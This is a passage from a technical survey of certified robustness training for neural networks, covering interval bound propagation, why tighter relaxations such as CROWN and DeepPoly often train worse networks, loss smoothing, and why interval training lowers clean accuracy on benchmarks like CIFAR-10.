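Almost all the benefit of batch normalisation came from the one hidden fully connected layer, which has by far the most inputs per neuron in such networks. The initialisation did not help by itself. Batch normalisation divides out the scale of the weights, which weakens the effect of choosing that scale carefully, although Shi and colleagues report that it does not cancel it. With the penalties in place, the initialisation removed another 0.8 points. The best previous result for a conventional network, excluding concurrent work, was 66.62% after 2,000 epochs and took about 20 times the total computation.

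### When interval training provably converges

These remedies are empirical, and for a while nobody had shown that gradient descent on interval bounds has to succeed at all. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved it for a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLUs and separates two classes. Only the first layer's weights change during training, starting from standard normal values, and the steps are infinitesimally small. The theorem needs these conditions:

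- Every input coordinate lies between ε and 1, and no training input is too close to zero.
- No two training inputs can become parallel vectors under any allowed perturbation.
- The radius is small. For $n$ training inputs with $d$ coordinates each and an allowed failure probability δ, ε may be at most of the order $\delta^2\lambda_0^2 / (d^{2.5} n^3)$, and a second limit of a similar kind also applies. Here $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the bound's gradients on different training inputs at the start.
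- The hidden layer is very wide. For a radius near zero, $m$ must be at least of the order $d^3 n^8 / (\delta\lambda_0)^2$.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, training reaches zero certified error on the training set, and the loss falls exponentially. At that point, the box bounds prove that the network is robust on every training input, so they no longer underestimate its robustness on those inputs.

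The conditions are so strict that the theorem does not apply to practical cases. For MNIST, $d^{2.5} n^3$ is about $4 \times 10^{21}$, which rules out a radius like 0.1 and any network small enough to store on a computer. The limit on the radius is the more interesting condition. In comparable theorems for ordinary training, enough width guarantees convergence, but here no width is enough once ε exceeds the limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a weakness of interval training, though it could also be a weakness of the proof.

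### Tighter bounds, worse networks

Tighter analyses often make training harder than loose boxes do, even though they should start from a smaller loss and penalise the network less for errors that only the analysis makes. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) measured the tightness of several analyses on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, using the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They then trained a network of the same design with each analysis at ε = 0.3 and certified it with the same analysis.

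| Analysis | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid zonotope with the zBox rule | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, linear bounds only | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN / DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hybrid zonotope is the most puzzling entry. On any given network, it certifies every input that boxes certify. Jovanović and colleagues point out that switching to the hybrid zonotope therefore cannot lower the certified accuracy of the weights that score highest with boxes. The best achievable certified accuracy is thus at least as high with the tighter analysis, and a perfect optimiser would reach it, but gradient descent did not.

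They found the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10, and with other initialisations, learning rates and optimisers. The only exception among their main results was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP's linear bounds reached 41.1% and boxes reached 40.4%. All of these experiments used large radii, 0.3 or 8/255, and the size of the radius matters.

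### CROWN-IBP step by step

CROWN-IBP is an attempt to get the benefits of both kinds of bound. Full CROWN substitutes back to the input for every neuron in every layer, and its computation grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP does the substitution only once:

1. Boxes pass through the network and give an interval $[l, u]$ for the input of each ReLU.
2. Each unstable ReLU gets DeepPoly's upper and lower lines, based on its interval. For an input $v$, the lower line is $v$ if $u > -l$, and 0 otherwise.
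3. The analysis writes each margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer and substitutes backwards through all the layers, taking the upper line where a coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative.
4. This leaves a linear function $g \cdot x' + b$ of the input, whose maximum over the region is $g \cdot x + \epsilon \sum_j |g_j| + b$.
5. The training loss is the cross-entropy on a weighted average of this bound and the plain box bound, with weight β on the former.

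The average is sound because both parts are upper bounds. In the usual version, β falls from 1 to 0 as the radius grows, so training ends using only the box bounds.

The example network at ε = 0.75 shows what each part contributes. Both hidden inputs range over [−0.5, 2.5], so the lower line is $v$ for both ReLUs. For C this gives

$$C - A = 1.25 - h_1 - h_2 \;\le\; 1.25 - 2x_1 \;\le\; 0.75,$$

which is exact, while boxes give 1.25. The linear bound also has a gradient on the weights $a$ and $c$, which the box bound does not. For B the comparison goes the other way. The margin is $0.5 - 2h_2$, and the linear bound is 1.5 because the lower line allows $h_2$ to be −0.5. Boxes use the fact that no ReLU is negative and get 0.5, which is exact.

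*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee et al., 2021) compared two schedules for β on CIFAR-10. Holding β at 1 keeps the tighter bound to the end of training. At radius 8/255 this gave a certified error of 73.34%, compared with 66.94% for the best published result with β falling to 0. At 2/255 constant β did better, with an error of 46.22% compared with 52.26% for falling β.

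### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues explain the paradox by two properties of an analysis other than tightness. One is continuity, which means that the output bounds never jump as the network's weights change gradually.

Their smallest example is the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, with one weight $w$ and $x$ between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 1 for $w$ between −1 and 1. When $w \le 0$, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by the line 0, which gives the correct bound of 1. Just above $w = 0$, it switches to the line $x + w$, and the bound drops to $w$, close to 0. The gradient there is +1, so an optimiser maximising the bound slowly increases $w$ to 1, although a tiny decrease in $w$ would have given the same bound at once.

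The hybrid zonotope bound jumps at a different place. If a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$ twice for $x \in [-1, 1]$ and subtracts one copy from the other, the output is always 0. For $w$ between −1 and 1, the ReLUs are unstable and the analysis treats the two copies as independent, which gives a lower bound of $-(1 + w)$. From $w = 1$ upwards, both units are always on and the copies cancel, so the bound jumps from −2 to 0. Below $w = 1$, gradient steps that raise the bound reduce $w$, which moves it away from the jump and towards −1, where both units are dead (always off).

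Boxes and DeepZ have no jumps. In DeepZ, the slope $u/(u - l)$ tends to 1 as $l$ rises to zero and to 0 as $u$ falls to zero, so the rule for unstable ReLUs approaches the rules for stable ones.

The other property is sensitivity. Suppose one shifts the first layer's weights by a distance $t$ along the gradient. Each output bound is then a function of $t$, made up of pieces that are ratios of polynomials, and the sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. For boxes and for hybrid zonotopes with the zBox rule it is 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear in $t$. For DeepZ a single unstable ReLU already adds an error term of $-ul/(u - l)$, which has degree 2 when $l$ and $u$ have degree 1. Each further layer multiplies the degree. With $M$ neurons per layer and $B + 2$ linear layers, the limit for DeepZ and CROWN is

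$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1},$$

which is 5.4 billion for five linear layers of 100 neurons. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. However, this number is only an upper limit. A function of enormous degree can still be nearly straight over the distance of one training step, so the formula needs support from measurements.

Jovanović and colleagues traced the bounds along the gradient direction for a trained MNIST network and found jumps in the three analyses where their theory predicts them. CROWN had the most. During certified training, the hybrid zonotope bounds jumped most often early on, while many ReLUs were still switching between stable and unstable. DeepZ was highly sensitive from early on. Every analysis that did worse than boxes on MNIST is discontinuous, sensitive or both, but with only five analyses, many other explanations would fit equally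 well.

A more direct test changes one property at a time, using looser versions of the box analysis. One version, which is continuous, widens each interval by a fixed amount ω at both ends before every ReLU. Another widens each end by an amount between 0 and ω that jumps back to 0 as the end moves, and a number $F$ sets how often it jumps. The jumping version is always at least as tight. On MNIST with ω = 1, the continuous version reached a certified accuracy of 80.0%, while the jumping version reached 81.8% with $F = 1$ but only 57.0% with $F = 1000$. At ω = 1.5, training with $F = 1000$ collapsed to 11.3%, the accuracy of a constant guess.

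So a few jumps are harmless, but many can ruin training even when the bound is tighter. But the test is flawed because the bound must also change steeply between jumps. Its slope there is $1 + \omega F$ at every ReLU layer, about 1,000 in the failed runs. Exploding gradients could therefore explain the collapse just as well as the jumps.

They also tried to repair the existing analyses. For example, always using $v$ as CROWN's lower line for unstable ReLUs removes its switch but creates a new jump where $u$ passes zero. Removing that jump too makes the bound much looser. None of the repaired versions outperformed boxes.

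### Smoothness of the loss surface

Lee and colleagues offer a related explanation based on how much the loss gradient changes from one step to the next. When the gradient changes little, a step that looks good locally does lower the loss, and momentum can build up over many steps. They proved that a step taken at the current, smaller radius reduces the loss at the target radius more when the gradient changes little and the gradients at the two radii point in similar directions.

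They trace the change to the slope $g$ in step 4 above, which they call the relaxed gradient approximation. Their theorem bounds the change in the loss gradient by three terms. Two depend on how $g$ and its derivative vary with the weights, and the third is proportional to the step size. Boxes are the special case where every line is flat and $g$ is always zero, so only the third term remains.

In the example at ε = 0.75, the bound for C has $g = (-2, 0)$. If a small change in the weights switched the lower line of $h_2$ from $v$ to 0, $g$ would become $(-1, -1)$. The loss would suddenly depend on $x_2$, and the gradients on the first-layer weights would change too.

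The theorem explains less than it seems to, because it assumes that the constant part $b$ of the linear bound varies smoothly with the weights. For boxes, $b$ is the entire bound, so the theorem largely assumes that the box loss is smooth. Jovanović and colleagues also object that analyses with jumps, including CROWN-IBP, do not meet the theorem's conditions.

The measurements are more convincing. Lee and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with boxes, CROWN-IBP (β = 1) and CAP, Wong and Kolter's method, which gives the same bounds as DeepZ. At the start of training, CAP had the lowest loss at 0.85, compared with 1.20 for CROWN-IBP and 1.64 for boxes. As the radius grew, the loss of the two tighter methods varied strongly along the gradient direction, and successive gradients often pointed in different directions. With boxes, the variation stayed small. At the end of training,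 boxes had the lowest certified error.

They then modified CROWN-IBP to make it both tight and smooth, by changing the lower line for each unstable ReLU. The line's slope starts at a random value between 0 and 1, takes one large gradient step towards a lower loss, and stops at 0 or 1. This tightens the bound and also sets more slopes to 0, which keeps $g$ steadier. Setting all the slopes to 0 made the loss even smoother but gave looser bounds and worse networks, so smoothness alone is not enough. The table gives certified errors, using the smaller of their two networks for CIFAR-10.

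| Setting | Boxes | CROWN-IBP (β = 1) | CAP | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.52% | 2.10% | 3.19% | 2.36% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.45% | 16.28% | 47.85% | 9.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% | 49.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% | 69.70% |

Both established tight methods outperform boxes at the smaller radius on each dataset and do worse at the larger one. The simple form of the paradox, that tighter bounds train worse networks, therefore holds mainly at large radii.

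### Smoothing the loss instead of loosening the bound

If jumps and roughness are the problem, one could keep the tight bound and smooth the loss. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the current weights θ by its average over random weights nearby:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = E_{\theta' \sim N(\theta,\, \sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta')\big].$$

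The smoothed loss is provably infinitely differentiable, and so has no jumps, as long as the original loss doesn't grow too fast. Smoothing also provably makes local minima shallower. If σ is too small, the bad minima remain, but too large a value removes the good ones as well.

For the one-weight network above, the smoothed CROWN bound with σ = 0.25 has a value of 0.60 and a slope of −1.1 at the jump. Gradient descent on this bound moves the weight towards the better side, which neither of the original slopes (0 on the left and +1 on the right) would make it do.

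Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. The first, PGPE, draws random changes $\eta_i$ to the weights, evaluates the loss at $\theta + \eta_i$ and $\theta - \eta_i$, multiplies each change by the difference between its two losses, and adds up the results. It doesn't need the derivative of the bound, so it works even with analyses that have none. But 256 evaluations cover only 128 directions in a space of thousands of weights or more. The second, RGS, averages the ordinary gradient at a few random points near $\theta$ (two in their experiments).

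RGS takes much less compute, but it does not really smooth a jump. At the jump in the one-weight network, half of the random points have slope 0 and half have slope +1, so RGS gives +0.5, which has the wrong sign. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not recover the smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous.

Using PGPE changed the ranking of the analyses. The table gives certified accuracies for a three-layer network with 5,000 to 7,000 weights. The same complete verifier certified every network here and in the experiments below, so the training bound did not directly affect the test.

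| Setting | Boxes, gradient | DeepPoly, gradient | Boxes, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

DeepPoly beats boxes in every setting with PGPE but loses in every setting with ordinary gradients. On an even smaller network of about 1,100 weights, PGPE raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.1 from 68.47% to 85.00% with the same bound and architecture, which is strong evidence that the optimiser had been limiting accuracy there. The comparison with boxes is less clean because the PGPE runs started from a network trained on PGD attacks. Such networks have very loose boxes, so box training had more to improve. At large radii, boxes with ordinary gradients remained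 the best of the four combinations.

RGS made it possible to train larger networks. The next table shows results for a five-layer network and includes the mixed loss MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues give no result for DeepPoly with plain gradients in three of the settings.

| Setting | Boxes | MTL-IBP | DeepPoly | DeepPoly with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 96.25% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
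| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 13.92% | 18.07% | – | 19.73% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.71% | 88.68% | – | 87.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12% | 29.62% | – | 25.25% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, replacing boxes with DeepPoly raised certified accuracy by 7.8 points without any smoothing, and RGS added another 1.75. Most of the gain over boxes therefore came from the tighter bound. On MNIST at 0.1, nearly all of the gain came from RGS.

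The main drawback is the computation required. Box training of the five-layer network on CIFAR-10 took one hour on a single GPU. DeepPoly with RGS took about 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or roughly 350 for the full 160 epochs. Balauca and colleagues estimated 48 GPU-hours per epoch for PGPE. RGS only doubles the work of each step, so most of the computation comes from DeepPoly, which was too slow for the seven-layer network in common use. That network reached 63.24% at 2/255 with MTL-IBP, well above the 59.34% of the best network trained with DeepPoly and RGS. For now, using the extra computation for a larger network improves results more than using it for a tighter bound.

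### The bound or the optimiser

An older result also seems to contradict the paradox, but it compares a successful run with a failed one. In their DiffAI paper, Mirman and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST that had a test error of 91.4% with boxes and 15.6% with hybrid zonotopes. Guessing the same class every time gives an error of 90%, so the box run had learned nothing. Boxes can work on this dataset. Using a different network, Jovanović and colleagues certified 52.0% of the test images at ε = 0.3 with boxes and 47.1% with hybrid zonotopes. The DiffAI result shows how badly box training can fail when the bounds become too loose, but it gives little information about which bound is better when both runs succeed.

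Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certified with boxes can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, so the expressiveness of box analysis is not an obvious obstacle either. Hybrid zonotopes, which give a tighter analysis, can certify any network that boxes can, so the result holds for them too. The proof does not establish how large the network must be or whether training would find it.

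At large radii, the evidence suggests that optimisation is the problem, though jumps and roughness in the loss are not the only cause. Balauca and colleagues took the five-layer network trained with boxes at 8/255 and continued training it with DeepPoly and RGS. Certified accuracy rose slightly, from 29.12% to 29.25%, whereas the same method had reached only 25.25% from a fresh start. Training on the tight bound therefore preserves good weights but does not find them on its own.

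Balauca and colleagues suspect that this is because a tight bound penalises too little. A large radius makes many more ReLUs unstable, and each one makes a proof harder. Training with boxes strongly penalises unstable ReLUs, even those an attacker couldn't exploit, while training with DeepPoly leaves many of them unstable. If so, the looseness of boxes is itself useful, and smoothing the loss would not replace it. Nobody has yet separated this effect from that of the loss's roughness.

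Tighter bounds also offer less benefit at large radii. Solver checks by Gowal and colleagues showed that box training at 8/255 already produces networks on which box bounds are nearly exact. At small radii, box bounds remain loose, and DeepPoly, CAP and CROWN-IBP train better networks than boxes do, often with ordinary gradient descent. The remaining obstacle there is mostly the computation that tight bounds require.

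## Why training on interval bounds lowers clean accuracy

The looseness of boxes seems to help certification at large radii, but IBP training makes the classifier much less accurate on ordinary images. In the CTBENCH experiments of Mao and colleagues, a seven-layer convolutional network classified 91.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after standard training, 67.5% after IBP training at ε = 2/255 and 48.5% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 26.8%. The drop was under one percentage point only on MNIST.

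Three explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. Robustness may inevitably lower accuracy, whatever the training method. Boxes may be unable to certify the functions that an accurate classifier has to compute. Or accurate networks with tight boxes may exist, but training may not find those networks because minimising the box bounds restricts the weights too much.

### What robustness itself costs

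If two images with different labels differ by at most ε in every pixel, a network that is robust on one must give the other the same label, which is wrong. If the largest pixel difference is between ε and 2ε, the network can classify both images correctly but cannot be robust on both, because their perturbation regions overlap. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* studies this limit using the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier when classes overlap, and argues that some loss of accuracy is inevitable.

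Networks trained on attacks give a rough measure of this loss of accuracy, since they are trained for robustness within the same region but without boxes. With PGD training, the CTBENCH network had a clean accuracy of 88.7% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 78.7% at 8/255 and 46.8% on TinyImageNet. Moving from standard training to PGD lowered clean accuracy by 2.6, 12.6 and 1.2 points, and moving from PGD to IBP lowered it by another 21.2, 30.2 and 20.0. At 8/255 the two networks had almost the same adversarial accuracy, 35.9% for PGD and 35.5% for IBP, so the further 30-point drop brought no measurable gain in resistance to attack.

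The adversarial accuracy of the PGD network is only an upper limit on its true robustness, so part of the 30 points could be accuracy given up for robustness that the PGD network lacks. The loss that robustness requires could also be larger or smaller than 12.6 points. Attacks succeed on more than half of the images that the PGD network classifies correctly, and making it robust on those too might lower its clean accuracy further, but a better training method might lose less. The step from PGD to IBP also combines the limits of boxes, the side effects of minimising them and anything else that a provable network has to give up.

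### Accurate networks with tight boxes exist

The limits of boxes are a mathematical question, and the first general answer was encouraging. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved the following. Let $f$ be a continuous real-valued function on a compact (closed and bounded) set Γ of inputs, and choose any error δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network $n$ such that, for every box $[a, b]$ in Γ,

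$$[l + \delta,\; u - \delta] \;\subseteq\; n^\#([a,b]) \;\subseteq\; [l - \delta,\; u + \delta],$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the true minimum and maximum of $f$ on the box and $n^\#$ is the interval analysis of the network. A single network does this for all boxes, large and small. The classical approximation theorem is the special case in which each box is a single point.

The classical theorem is not enough here, because two networks can compute the same function and have very different bounds. One example is the ramp that equals 1 up to $x = 0$, falls to 0 at $x = 1$ and stays there. Both of these networks compute it:

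$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)).$$

For $x$ in [0, 2], interval bounds give [−1, 2] for the first network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second. In the second network, the outer ReLU removes impossible values before they propagate.

The proof by Baader and colleagues uses the same kind of clipping. They cut $f$ horizontally into slices of height at most δ/2 and build a small network for each slice, clipping its output so that the analysis can never be wrong by more than the height of the slice. They arrange the slices so that at most two contribute an error to each end of the final interval, which keeps the total error at each end within δ.

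The theorem also applies to the function that a trained network computes, so for any accurate network there is another with nearly the same outputs, and interval bounds can certify almost everything on it that a complete verifier could certify on the original. The exceptions are inputs whose worst-case margin is closer to zero than the approximation error. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find such a network, either the network being trained was too small or the optimiser failed.

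Network size could be a serious obstacle. The construction by Baader and colleagues adds up local bumps placed on the cells of a grid, and the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the number of pixels. They left open how large the network has to be.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result, again for continuous functions on a compact domain, from ReLU to any "squashable" activation. Roughly, these are activations, such as the sigmoid, that can be used to build a function that levels off on both sides. According to later work, the paper also shows that two hidden layers are enough, and that rewriting an arbitrary network into a form that can be analysed with boxes is NP-hard.

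### Three points that no network can fully certify

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three points on a line, labelled −1 at $x = -2$, +1 at $x = 0$ and −1 at $x = 2$. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at all three for every radius below 1. They prove that no feed-forward ReLU network of any size or shape allows interval analysis to certify this robustness for every radius below 1.

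The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a network $f$ exists. It is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity $f(-1) = f(1) = 0$. By the paper's main theorem, if a network gives the same output at several inputs, then some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs has an interval output that contains the shared value. So some interval $[a, b]$ with $-1 < a \le b < 1$ has an interval output that contains 0. This interval lies inside $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$ for some ε below 1, so the analysis cannot prove the label of the middle point at that radius.

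The result seems to contradict the approximation theorem, but a small family of networks shows how both can be true. For a number $t$ between 0 and 1, let

$$f_t(x) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - t)}{1 - t}.$$

Each of these networks is positive exactly between −1 and 1, so it is robust at all three points for every radius below 1. At the outer points boxes prove this in full. At the middle point, only one of the two ReLUs can be on at a time, but boxes allow both to take their highest value together. For ε above $t$ the lower bound is therefore

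$$1 - \frac{2(\epsilon - t)}{1 - t},$$

which is positive only if $\epsilon < (1 + t)/2$. With $t = 0$ the network is $1 - |x|$, and boxes prove the middle point for radii below 0.5. With $t = 0.9$ they prove it for radii below 0.95. So for every radius below 1 there is a network that works, but no single network works for all of them. The networks also become steeper as the limit approaches, with a slope of 10 at $t = 0.9$.

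The approximation theorem fixes the error δ before choosing the network. Close enough to a decision boundary, the true margin is smaller than δ, so the theorem guarantees nothing there, and the impossibility result applies. Mirman and colleagues present this three-point impossibility result as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. That claim seems too strong, because the benchmarks test a single fixed radius and the result does not rule out high certified accuracy at any radius below the limit.

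They also proved a result for a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points are 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly +1 or −1 at each point. For any radius α between 0 and 1, no such ReLU network allows boxes to prove robustness at

$$\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$$

or more of these points. At α = 0.5 the limit is reached with nine points. A network with one hidden layer can still be robust on any such set for every radius below 1, so the restriction comes from the analysis. The networks in certified training have more layers, and the theorem does not cover them.

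The main theorem of the published version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022), is that no network computing a non-invertible function can have precise interval bounds everywhere. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) recall in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that networks with such bounds cannot compute certain convex, piecewise-linear functions of one variable, and the theorem implies that $|x|$ is one of them. Analyses tighter than interval bounds are also limited. According to Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, even the most precise analysis that relaxes each ReLU separately fails to prove some true properties of some ReLU networks.

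None of these theorems implies that clean accuracy must drop by 20 or 30 points at the benchmark radii. They leave open whether a network of practical size could avoid the drop, and whether gradient descent would find such a network.

### Propagation tightness

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies what box training does to the weights. It defines the propagation tightness τ of an output as the output's exact width divided by the width of its box. A τ of 1 means that the box is exact, and a τ near 0 means that almost all of the box's width is over-approximation.

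For linear layers $W_1, \ldots, W_L$ without ReLUs, the exact width depends on the absolute value of the product of the layers and the box width on the product of their absolute values, as in the earlier two-layer example. If every input has the same radius ε, it cancels, and for output $i$

$$\tau_i = \frac{\big(|W_L \cdots W_1|\,\mathbf{1}\big)_i}{\big(|W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\mathbf{1}\big)_i}.$$

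In the example network at ε = 0.25, every ReLU is on. The exact row for A is (2, 0), but boxes use (2, 2), so A's tightness is 2/4 = 0.5. After the last layer is merged, the tightness is 1 for the margin of B and 0.5 for the margin of C, which is why boxes failed only on C.

Smaller boxes are not necessarily tighter, since doubling all the weights of one layer doubles both widths and leaves τ unchanged. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues, which keeps box widths constant across layers, therefore does not improve tightness.

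With ReLUs, the exact width is hard to compute, so Mao and colleagues used a local version. They kept only the units that are on at the unperturbed input and applied the formula to the remaining weights. This is exact for very small regions, where no unit switches. They checked it against an exact solver on a three-layer MNIST network trained at ε = 0.05. The average relative error was at most about 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1.

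### When boxes are exact

Mao and colleagues also worked out when a two-layer linear network has exact boxes for every input region. Each input $j$ reaches output $i$ by one path through each hidden unit $k$, and the path contributes the product of its two weights. Boxes are exact only if none of these products cancel:

$$\Big|\sum_k (W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\Big| = \sum_k \big|(W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\big|.$$

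So all nonzero paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. The example network breaks this rule, for instance on its two paths from $x_2$ to A.

The condition also links different outputs. For any two inputs, two outputs and hidden unit connected by non-zero weights, four paths run through the unit. Each weight occurs in two of these paths, so the product of all four is a square and therefore positive. If boxes are exact, each path has the same sign as the corresponding entry of $W_2 W_1$, so the product of those four entries must also be positive, and any three of their signs determine the fourth. For $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 when $d = 10$.

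This severely restricts a classifier, because the logits of any two classes must either move in the same direction for every input or in opposite directions for every input. With ten classes, at least five must move together for every pixel, so that brightening a given pixel raises all five logits or lowers them all. The network can then distinguish those classes only by how much their logits move.

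ReLUs do not remove the problem. If all paths from an input to an output have the same sign, the output either never decreases or never increases as that input grows. Such a network cannot compute $|x|$ or classify the three points from the impossibility proof. It also cannot detect a difference between neighbouring pixels regardless of which one is brighter, though this is useful for finding edges.

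Two facts weaken this conclusion. First, local tightness depends only on the units that are on at a given input. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which computes $|x|$, has a local tightness of 1 everywhere except at zero, so boxes are loose only on regions that contain zero. Second, zero weights can remove the looseness for some functions. The outputs $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ violate the sign rule, but if a hidden layer carries $x_1$ and $x_2$ in separate units, each input-output pair has only one path and boxes are exact. A network with enough units to keep its inputs separate can therefore avoid some of the restriction.

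### Width and depth

Mao and colleagues showed that a narrow layer can greatly enlarge interval bounds. They considered data that lie in a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. A linear network with a hidden layer of $k$ units can reconstruct every such data point perfectly, but not the perturbation regions, because they extend outside the subspace. The radius of the smallest box around the reconstructed region is on average about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$ times the input radius, and layer-by-layer analysis gives about $2k/\pi$ times. For $k = 100$, these factors are about 8 and 64. If the hidden layer is as wide as the input, it can copy the input, and both factors are 1.

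Before training, however, wider layers have looser boxes. With random weights the exact sum over $n$ hidden units partly cancels while the box sum does not, so for a two-layer linear network

$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}},$$

or 0.056 for 500 units. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth. For two-layer ReLU networks, it is higher by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ because only half of the units are on.

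Mao and colleagues used IBP to train networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that box bounds could certify. This share peaked at seven layers. Tightness fell up to that depth and then rose again, which they interpret as stronger regularisation in the deeper networks. Deeper networks are also harder to optimise on box bounds, so regularisation may not be the only reason. As they widened the seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width, the certified share rose steadily and tightness fell gradually.

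Doubling the width of the IBP-trained network raised clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 67.9% to 68.1% at 2/255 and from 47.4% to 47.8% at 8/255. Certified accuracy rose by 0.3 points at the smaller radius but fell by 0.2 at the larger one. Widening the layers of a much smaller fully connected MNIST network from 100 to 400 units raised clean accuracy from 85.7% to 90.3% and certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9% at ε = 0.1. Capacity therefore matters when networks are small, but doubling the width of the standard network recovers almost none of the lost accuracy. The theorems don't rule out that a vastly larger network would recover it.

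### How box training changes the weights

Training on box bounds raises tightness. In the example network, the gradient step worked out earlier raises the tightness of A from 0.5 to 0.52, and after 14 such steps it is 0.76, because the $x_2$ weights shrink while the $x_1$ weights grow.

Mao and colleagues proved a limited general version for linear networks with inputs between −1 and 1. They assume that every input-output pair has the same tightness and that changes to the weights affect the exact matrix much less, in relative terms, than the matrix that boxes use. If the exact map enlarges the input radius by at most a factor $M$, a ratio of $1/(1 + 4M)$ is small enough. Under these assumptions, a small gradient step that lowers the extra loss the box adds to the clean loss does not reduce tightness, to first order. The theorem does not cover the clean loss, which may push the weights in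 another direction.

The measurements do not depend on these assumptions. On a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, tightness after IBP training rose with the training radius to 0.98, where the boxes were almost exact. PGD training barely changed tightness. The high tightness greatly reduced clean accuracy. It also reduced certified accuracy for radii up to 0.005 (a little over 1/255), but improved it from 0.01 upwards.

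Shi and colleagues found that box training also tightens the bounds by switching units off. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues list sparser activations as a general property of certified networks, but their measurements on unperturbed images show no consistent pattern across datasets. In some settings, certified training left more units active than adversarial training did. After standard training, 43.0% of units were active on MNIST and 35.8% on CIFAR-10.

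Sparsity does not explain the loss of accuracy well either. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, networks trained with two newer methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, had fewer active units than networks trained with plain IBP but were more accurate. At ε = 0.3, the same two methods kept more units active than IBP did, but on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, no certified method did so. Inactive units may therefore harm accuracy when the task needs them, but a low share of active units is not harmful in itself.

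### Whether high tightness is what costs accuracy

If box training restricts the weights more than robustness requires, then a weaker version of it should improve clean accuracy without lowering certified accuracy. SABR can be used to test this because it applies the box analysis only to a smaller box around an attacked input. Its setting λ is the size of that box relative to the full region, so λ = 1 gives IBP training and λ = 0 gives PGD training. Mao and colleagues reduced λ on the seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while still certifying the full region with a complete verifier. Tightness fell sharply, and both clean and certified accuracy rose until λ reached 0.4, where tightness dropped below 0.5. This is the best evidence for over-regularisation, because the rise in certified accuracy shows that robustness alone does not explain the clean accuracy IBP had lost.

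CTBENCH compared six certified training methods. At small radii (0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10), methods with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At larger radii, the relation was unclear, and networks with similar tightness could differ a lot in certified accuracy.

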